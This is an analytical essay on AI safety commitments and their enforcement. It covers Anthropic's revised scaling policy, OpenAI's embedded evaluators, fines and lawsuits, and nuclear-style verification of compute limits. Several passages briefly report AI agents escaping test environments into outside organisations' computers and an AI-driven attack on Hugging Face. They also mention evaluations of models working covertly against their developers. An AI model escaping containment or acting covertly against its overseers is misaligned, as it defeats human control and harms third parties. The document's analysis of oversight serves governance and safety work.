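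Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe. A company that reasons this way can sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone, as in the stag hunt between two rival states.

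The new policy does keep a conditional pledge to delay development. It covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if necessary in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
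- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A close contest in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these two situations. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although that is where a race would be most dangerous. The second condition is also hard to meet because every relevant competitor must be careful. If there are four, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is only about 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

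Under the October 2024 rules, a company had to add safeguards if it was unsure whether its model was dangerous. The 2026 rules on delay instead favour going ahead in cases of doubt, because a company that is unsure about its competitors has no duty to wait.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, treats competitors differently. Its April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. This design is stronger on paper because the safeguards stay in force until OpenAI has evidence for relaxing them, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to delay until it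 has evidence for delaying. Both companies judge the evidence themselves, even though they have an interest in the result.

Anthropic's reasoning supports a conditional pledge when another developer would soon create the same danger anyway, because a company that stops alone then gives up its position and prevents very little. A conditional pledge is hard to defend when the danger comes from the company's own systems. In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. A developer that can't contain its agents adds to the risk whether or not its competitors can contain theirs, so pausing to fix the containment would help even if nobody else paused.

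### The argument for flexibility

Many people outside the company saw version 3.0 as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had meant its pledge to depend on other companies, it could have said so in 2023. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

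Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the new version in the post that accompanied it. First, the capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but the same tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

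Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily. It openly admitted the problem instead, which deserves some credit because quietly weakened definitions would have been harder to detect.

The original pledge also had some effect. Anthropic says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own assessment, but the classifiers exist and outsiders can check when the frameworks were published.

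Uncertainty is a good reason to let a company change its tests and safeguards as it learns, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone, and at short notice, when the pledge stops applying. Arms control treaties have long allowed for changed circumstances. A member can leave the NPT, for example, but it must give three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events led it to leave. A safety framework could likewise require a company to announce a weaker rule ninety days before first using it. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to object before the company gained anything from the change. This delay would raise $a$ without fixing any test in advance.

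### How far companies have kept their word

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses a rubric to score the companies' public disclosures against those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent.

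These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it would look the same as one that broke it. The researchers found many commitments so vaguely worded that it was unclear what would satisfy them, and more than two years later they still considered the companies' actions highly uncertain. They also criticised the design of the commitments because it included no system for monitoring or reporting. In the formula above, $p$ was close to zero for any breach that a company could keep private.

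At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published on time, and some missed the deadline. But a company could meet the deadline with a framework that required very little of it, so publication is weak evidence of restraint.

The philosopher Rosenstock (2023) warns in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a signal can lose its connection with good behaviour once companies know that others reward it. A published scorecard based on public documents carries that risk, because a company can raise its score most easily by publishing more documents.

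### The promises and pauses of 2026

To reassure people after the agent incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Time lost in a pause is a sunk cost, and a delayed release resembles the installment cost that CSET saw in Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude. Neither step ties a company's hands, because the company can resume training or release the model when it chooses.

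A careless company would have been less willing to bear these costs, but it might also have paused if it feared lawsuits or another break-in. So the pauses are better evidence that the companies worried about their own systems than that they would hold back to reassure a competitor.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 29 September leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump used the accord to encourage companies to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator. It was still unclear who would pay these evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report.

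Promises like these bind a company only through its reputation, so their wording matters. A company could satisfy a promise to work with an auditor by commissioning almost any audit. Altman had promised more specifically that evaluators would have "employee-like access", so when OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, critics could see where it fell short.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

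Anthropic moved first by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

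OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms of all four agreements. The table compares the agreements with the clearest publication rules.

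| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
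| Apollo Research at OpenAI | For four months, whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | For six weeks, selected tests of model behaviour and a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

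METR's first task at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed more than this. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. To thezvi, this looks much like contract work. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

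Other critics focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots, and complained that nobody had access to the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

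Employees may also be reluctant to speak to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, their former colleagues have reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

These details determine whether an evaluator changes a company's incentives. Suppose a company would gain 20 by hiding a serious problem and lose 100 if the public found out. It will fix the problem only if it expects at least a 20 per cent chance of exposure. An evaluator that has a 60 per cent chance of finding the problem and can publish freely is more than enough. If the company must approve publication and would approve only one damaging finding in five, the chance of exposure falls to 12 per cent, and the company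 does better by hiding the problem. A narrow scope has a similar effect. If the problem has only a 30 per cent chance of falling within the agreed scope, the same evaluator has just an 18 per cent chance of exposing it, even with full publishing rights.

Transluce has negotiated partial remedies. It will disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can tell readers if redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the unredacted report. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem without leaving a sign, although the public would still learn only that something was missing.

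Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. Security researchers often grant such a delay, because publishing a weakness immediately would help attackers. But the delay needs a fixed end date, or the company could use it to block publication.

Good access may not be enough if investigators have too little time. METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

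Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic will pay its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding firms that have significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from being the external reviewer of its risk reports. That rule doesn't cover embedded evaluators, but it is hard to see why they should meet a lower standard.

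By late November, METR was at work inside Anthropic, OpenAI had signed its agreements, and Transluce was due to start in early December. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. A company under that much political pressure would probably have admitted some evaluators whether or not it cared about safety, so the decision is weak evidence about its intentions. The evaluators may still be useful, because a regulator doesn't need to know whether a company is sincere if evaluators inside it have the right to publish and would expose a breach.

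### Statutes and lawsuits

The greatest weakness of a voluntary safety pledge is that the company can quickly rewrite its own framework. A statute makes the pledge harder to change because the company can't repeal it. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three have led to requirements that frontier developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

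Such laws mostly let the developer decide how much to promise. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a modest one. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it probably faces no statutory penalty for missing the more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy. Legislators could prevent weak frameworks by setting a minimum standard themselves, or by giving someone outside the company the power to reject them.

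The penalty also has to be large enough to deter the company. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue running at $65 billion a year, as news reports put Anthropic's in the summer of 2026, the largest fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. If breaking the rule lets the company release a model a month early, and that brings in an extra $500 million a month for a year, the company gains $6 billion in revenue. Even if half of that goes on running the model, the remaining $3 billion exceeds the fine. If the company thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being fined, the expected fine is about $1 billion, a third of that gain.

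The actual maximum fine could be much smaller, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. If that turnover had been $10 billion, the limit would be $300 million, less than two days of revenue at the current rate. American penalties are smaller still. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which this company would earn in about eight minutes. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

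Fines of this size won't deter a company that expects to gain billions by breaking its pledge, although they could matter to one that is nearly indifferent. An order to stop selling a model would be a stronger deterrent. At sales of $65 billion a year, each day off the market worldwide would cost about $178 million, so eleven days would cost as much as the largest European fine. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but only within the EU, so the company would lose less.

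California is testing whether a court can make it costly for an AI company to break its safety promises. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on a statute about AI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes in its conduct and make it give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

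Taking away profits matches the penalty to the gain, which a fixed fine can't do. It still isn't enough of a deterrent on its own, because a company that expects to lose such a case half the time would expect to keep half the profit. The state also has to find out what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, and that the office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents.

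If the suit succeeds, companies will have more reason to keep their existing promises and less reason to make new ones, because a developer that has said nothing about safety has made no promise that a court could find deceptive. This is another argument for a legal minimum that applies to every developer, including those that promise nothing.

### Antitrust and joint pauses

American antitrust law could make it legally risky for AI developers to agree to slow down, even if they all want to. The law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of competitors that agree to limit what they sell. Two developers that agreed to delay their next models could face an antitrust claim even if safety was their only motive. Their customers would get fewer products, and a prosecutor could suspect that the companies just wanted to save money on training.

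Conditional pledges partly avoid this legal difficulty. Anthropic can publish the conditions under which it would delay a model, and a competitor can publish similar ones, without making an agreement with each other. Each then responds to what the other does, much as the superpowers did during the nuclear test moratorium. The legal risk grows if they negotiate the terms in private.

A government can remove most of that risk by legally requiring every developer to wait, because the companies then make no agreement among themselves. The US Defense Production Act offers narrower protection, giving companies a defence against antitrust claims for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Under either arrangement, each company would want proof that the others had stopped, but the training records that could provide it are among their most valuable trade secrets.

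## Setting the standard for verification

Inspectors can make it unlikely that a developer is secretly training a forbidden model, but they can't prove that it isn't. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, acknowledged the same problem with weapons in the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification. Governments therefore have to decide how much verification is enough. Before anyone chooses a method, the parties to an AI agreement have to settle which violation matters, how soon inspectors must find it, how likely they must be to find it, and how many false alarms they can tolerate.

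Governments that start with the verification method may limit whatever is easiest to count. In the 1970s the superpowers' SALT treaties limited missile launchers instead of warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that nobody could verify warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused, while satellites could in theory detect launchers. But the first treaty left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a government could reliably verify that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations and still not know whether the limit addressed the danger.

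### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that these figures are not the minimum that a bomb requires, though people often take them for it. Moore also explains that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change is politically sensitive, and the figures for enriched uranium have not changed since 1980.

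How soon inspectors must find a diversion depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates these conversion times:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months |

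The estimates are deliberately cautious, assuming that the state already has the facilities, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should aim to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, though they can take longer where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

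### "Adequate" and "effective"

American officials argued for years about how good verification had to be. In the 1970s they required it to be "adequate". The Reagan administration changed this to "effective", which the Heritage Foundation describes as a stricter standard that put more emphasis on on-site inspection. Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*).

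Krass, writing for SIPRI, defended adequacy in almost the same words. He thought a standard that treated every violation as equally important would not survive the political tensions it created. Secretary of State James Baker later added to Nitze's definition that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. In *FMCT Verification*, Ford (2009) calls the combined Nitze-Baker standard the closest thing to an official American test.

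Whether a violation is significant depends on who signs the agreement. Ford considers a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. If China had between 200 and 300 warheads, secretly making material for 30 more would not entirely upset the strategic balance, but material for one or two would matter a great deal in a country that had none. In AI, two governments that mainly fear falling behind can tolerate a secret training run much smaller than their own. If they fear a model that could escape control or help terrorists build a weapon, they may be unable to tolerate even one secret run by a developer well behind the frontier.

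Nitze's "in time" also sets a deadline for inspectors. Let $t_d$ be the time from the start of a violation to its detection, $t_r$ the time the other party needs to respond, and $t_b$ the time from the start of the violation until the violator benefits. The standard requires $t_d + t_r \leq t_b$. Suppose a secret training run takes 100 days, and the developer needs another 60 to test and adapt the model before benefiting from it. If other governments need 90 days to respond, inspectors must detect the run within 70 days of its start. Even a thorough annual inspection would usually come too late.

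### New START before and after its expiry

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year. Up to ten inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons, where the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The other eight were for purposes such as confirming that a weapon had been destroyed.

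Checking ten missiles a year would probably have exposed a large violation but not a small one. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and thirty checks over three years a 96 per cent chance. If it had put them on only 1 per cent, ten checks would have had less than a 10 per cent chance. The U.S. Senate committee could accept this because a small violation would have made little difference. American submarines at sea would still have survived an attack, and the United States could have responded by loading more warheads onto its own missiles. An AI agreement could rely on so few inspections only if small violations were equally harmless and the other side could respond as easily.

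On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that it halted the required data exchanges too. Both governments said they still observed the limits.

The United States retaliated by revoking Russian inspectors' visas and withholding data of its own. In *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, Dodge (2025), a critic of the treaty, doubts that Russia cared. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* likewise concludes that responding to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification.

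New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026). In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions. The Kremlin was still calling for negotiations in late September, as DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports.

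Russia's offer resembled the nuclear test moratorium, but a nuclear test is much easier to detect than an extra warhead inside a missile. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, had warned senators in 2010 that without the treaty, planners would have to guess at Russia's strength and might build too little or too much.

### A significant quantity that shrinks

The closest AI equivalent to a significant quantity is a limit on training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a limit as a proxy for danger, because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

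Suppose each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. This is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP that lasts 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, then requires

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 2{,}900 \text{ chips}.$$

That is about 290,000 chip-days. If the work divided perfectly, 29,000 chips could finish in ten days, or 800 chips in a year. The IAEA similarly plans for both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. An AI standard should therefore count chip-days, because a limit on the number of chips alone would miss a long run on few chips.

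The plutonium needed for a bomb will stay about the same over the next two years, but the compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability will probably fall, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same model will need a ninth of the compute after two years, so about 320 chips could train it in 100 days.

The result is sensitive to the assumed threefold rate. At twofold a year, the number of chips would be about 720, and at fivefold about 120. If chips also doubled in speed over the two years, 160 would be enough at the threefold rate.

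Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At the threefold rate, the example would need fewer than 1,000 chips after one year and about 36 after four. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a developer could spread a large run across several of them. Eventually the compute limit would cover many ordinary companies and universities. Such a limit can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but it will become harder to enforce each year.

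### Keeping the threshold up to date

A government could update the limit in several ways. The table assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Rule | Limit after two years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Allows a model that would take $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train today |
| Scheduled cut to a third each year | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Wrong if progress is faster or slower |
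| Regular expert review | Whatever the reviewers decide | Slow and open to political pressure |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Follows the largest run | Rises even though dangerous models need less compute |
| Tests of the model's capabilities | No limit in FLOP | The result may come only after training |

The schedule can be too strict or too lenient. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, training the original model would still take $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after two years, so the schedule would ban some runs less than half that size. If they improved fivefold a year, training the model would take only $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and the schedule would allow runs almost three times as large.

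A review could correct such errors, but the IAEA's figures have lasted a long time, which suggests that officials might not agree on a change. It seems better to make the schedule the default and let the parties alter it by agreement. If they then disagreed, the limit would keep falling instead of going out of date. Capability tests could help them adjust it. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature, but if a model trained below the limit turned out to be dangerous, the limit would clearly be too high.

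### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they need to know how large a sample to take. Suppose a developer is misusing 1 per cent of its chips. The chance that 300 random checks all miss the misuse is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which would require 23, 69 or 230 checks here.

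The agency calculates the sample size as

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $D$ is how many a violator would have to tamper with to divert a significant quantity, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing them all. In a group of 100,000 chips, inspectors need 104 checks to find a run on 2,900 of them with 95 per cent probability. Two years later, when the violator needs only 320 chips, they need 932 checks.

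These figures are correct only if checking a misused chip always reveals the misuse. If it does so only half the time, the 300 checks in the first example have a 78 per cent chance of detecting misuse instead of 95. The misuse must also be happening during the check or leave a record. Most importantly, random sampling gives no information about chips that are missing from the list. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres and checking declared ones as separate tasks.

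Inspectors can also try to account for all the time that chips are in use, but their records will contain errors. Plants that process nuclear material in bulk have the same problem, because their measurements never balance exactly and a state may be able to hide a diversion within the error. For example, 100,000 chips supply 10 million chip-days in 100 days, and the forbidden run uses 2.9 per cent of that. If the accounts have a standard error of 1 per cent and inspectors raise an alarm only when the discrepancy reaches three standard errors, they will miss the run slightly more than half the time. After two years, when the run uses 0.32 per cent, they will almost always miss it.

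### What a false alarm does to the evidence

Suppose that one of 1,000 sites is breaking the rules. A test detects a violator 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites. On average it produces 0.95 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.02 \times 999} \approx 4.5\%.$$

Most alarms are false because violations are rare. The IAEA generally keeps the false alarm probability small, for example at 1 per cent, but even that rate would raise the chance that a flagged site has committed a violation only to about 9 per cent. Combining the test with other evidence helps more. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* includes a party's compliance history among the factors in judging whether verification is effective. If a site's record already suggested a 10 per cent chance of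 a violation, a flag would raise that to 84 per cent.

A second test can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a site that fails both has a 69 per cent chance of being guilty. Requiring a site to fail both tests lowers the chance of catching a real violator only slightly, from 95 to 90 per cent. But the mistakes may not be independent, because an unusual but legal program could fail both tests.

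The parties also need enough staff to investigate alarms. Monthly tests of 1,000 sites would produce about 240 false alarms a year. The commission that handled disputes under New START's predecessor issued 155 agreements and statements in 15 years. Diplomats working at that pace could not deal with every alarm, so technical staff would have to resolve most of them first.

### When detection deters

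As with a company's safety pledge, detection deters a violation only if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain ($pL > g$). If the gain is 200 and inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations, the penalty must exceed about 222. This assumes the violator keeps its gain after being caught, as a developer would if it had already finished training and copied the weights.

Detecting violations earlier can strengthen deterrence more than detecting them more often. If inspectors find the run early enough to stop it, the violator gains only when they miss it, so the condition becomes $pL > (1-p)g$ and any penalty above about 22 is enough. Improving late detection from 90 to 99 per cent would still leave the required penalty above 200.

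Here $p$ is the probability that a violation is punished, not just detected. If governments detect 90 per cent of violations but act on only half of those, $p$ is 0.45. The penalty, whether sanctions, the loss of chips or even sabotage, must then be about twice as large as it would be if they acted on every violation they detected. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party that may be punished while innocent has less to gain by complying.

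The U.S. Senate committee thought Russia had little reason to break New START, since economic pressure would probably shrink its nuclear forces anyway. A developer that wants to train a larger model has much more to gain by cheating, so an AI agreement would need stronger verification or a larger penalty.

### What to do about an ambiguous finding

Even an accurate inspection can leave doubt about whether a discrepancy was deliberate. Under New START, if a missile carried fewer warheads than declared, the discrepancy was probably a mistake. If it carried more than declared, but the same number as other missiles of its type, a single case could also have been a mistake, but several would have suggested cheating. Clear definitions prevent some disputes, and the first START treaty contained 124 definitions. An AI agreement would have to specify, for instance, whether further training of an old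 model counts towards that model's total compute.

The parties should agree in advance how to respond to doubt, because once there is an accusation each will prefer the rule that helps its own case. They can match the response to the chance of guilt. A measure that would do harm $C$ to an innocent party and prevent harm $H$ by a guilty one is worth taking once the chance of guilt exceeds $C/(C+H)$. If $H$ is 50, questions with a $C$ of 0.5 are justified at about 1 per cent, a temporary halt with a $C$ of 5 at about 9 per cent, and sanctions with a $C$ of 50 at 50 per cent. In the earlier example, one failed test would justify questions, and a second would justify a halt and possibly sanctions.

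A standard could set out these steps:

1. The operator preserves its records and explains the finding within a few days.
2. Inspectors check again with a different method. They also record minor discrepancies, so that they can recognise the patterns that James Baker worried about.
3. If doubt remains, they get wider access. The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate, but it normally has to consult the state and agree on the additional access. An AI agreement should set a deadline so that a violator can't use the consultations to finish training.
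4. If the operator refuses access, the parties treat the refusal as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues suggest this, and add that they could also presume a refusal to be hiding a more serious violation.
5. Training at the site stops while the investigation continues, if the chance of guilt is high enough to justify the cost. The operator can resume if inspectors clear it.

The standard should also cover inspections that never take place. The IAEA counts its inability to meet an inspection objective as a possible anomaly, whatever the reason. A similar rule would require the parties to an AI agreement to arrange another way of checking once inspections had been suspended for a fixed period, even for an innocent reason such as a pandemic.

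## Verifying AI development without giving away secrets

A state may refuse inspections even if it isn't cheating, because inspectors who can check for cheating can usually see other things too. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They say fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, since a state could always open its territory until nobody doubted its compliance.

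In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement needs transparency, meaning that the watching state detects cheating often enough to deter it. It also needs security, meaning that the watching state doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Without discounting for time, the transparency requirement is

$$(\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda))\,S \geq \lambda G - k.$$

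Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons in one round, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is what the two states save by having an agreement, $G$ is what the weapons are worth to the cheater, and $k$ is the cost of trying. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, $G$ is 100, $k$ is 2 and $S$ is 30. Cheating for one round is worth 18, so deterring it requires at least a 60 per cent chance that the cheater loses the savings of 30. For that, $\tau$ must be at least 50 per cent.

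The inspected state could also shut the inspectors out and arm openly. Doing so is also worth 18 to it, so the agreement must give it at least that much, which leaves 12 to reward the inspecting state for not exploiting what it has seen. If satellites and spies would detect only 30 per cent of secret efforts, the two states need inspections. Unrestricted visits might detect nearly everything but reveal information worth 40 in a war, so the inspected state would refuse them. Both states would accept inspections that detected 80 per cent of efforts and revealed information worth 5.

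Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have exposed how small its stocks were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's security guarantee. The same governments were able to limit battleships without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards.

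Protecting secrets during an inspection is harder for AI than for missiles in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights then has the model. The weights, training data and code would be the best evidence of what a developer did, but they are also what a rival would most like to steal.

### Telling one use from another

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, developed the idea of a "dead zone" for arms control by comparing 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They asked how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

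| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

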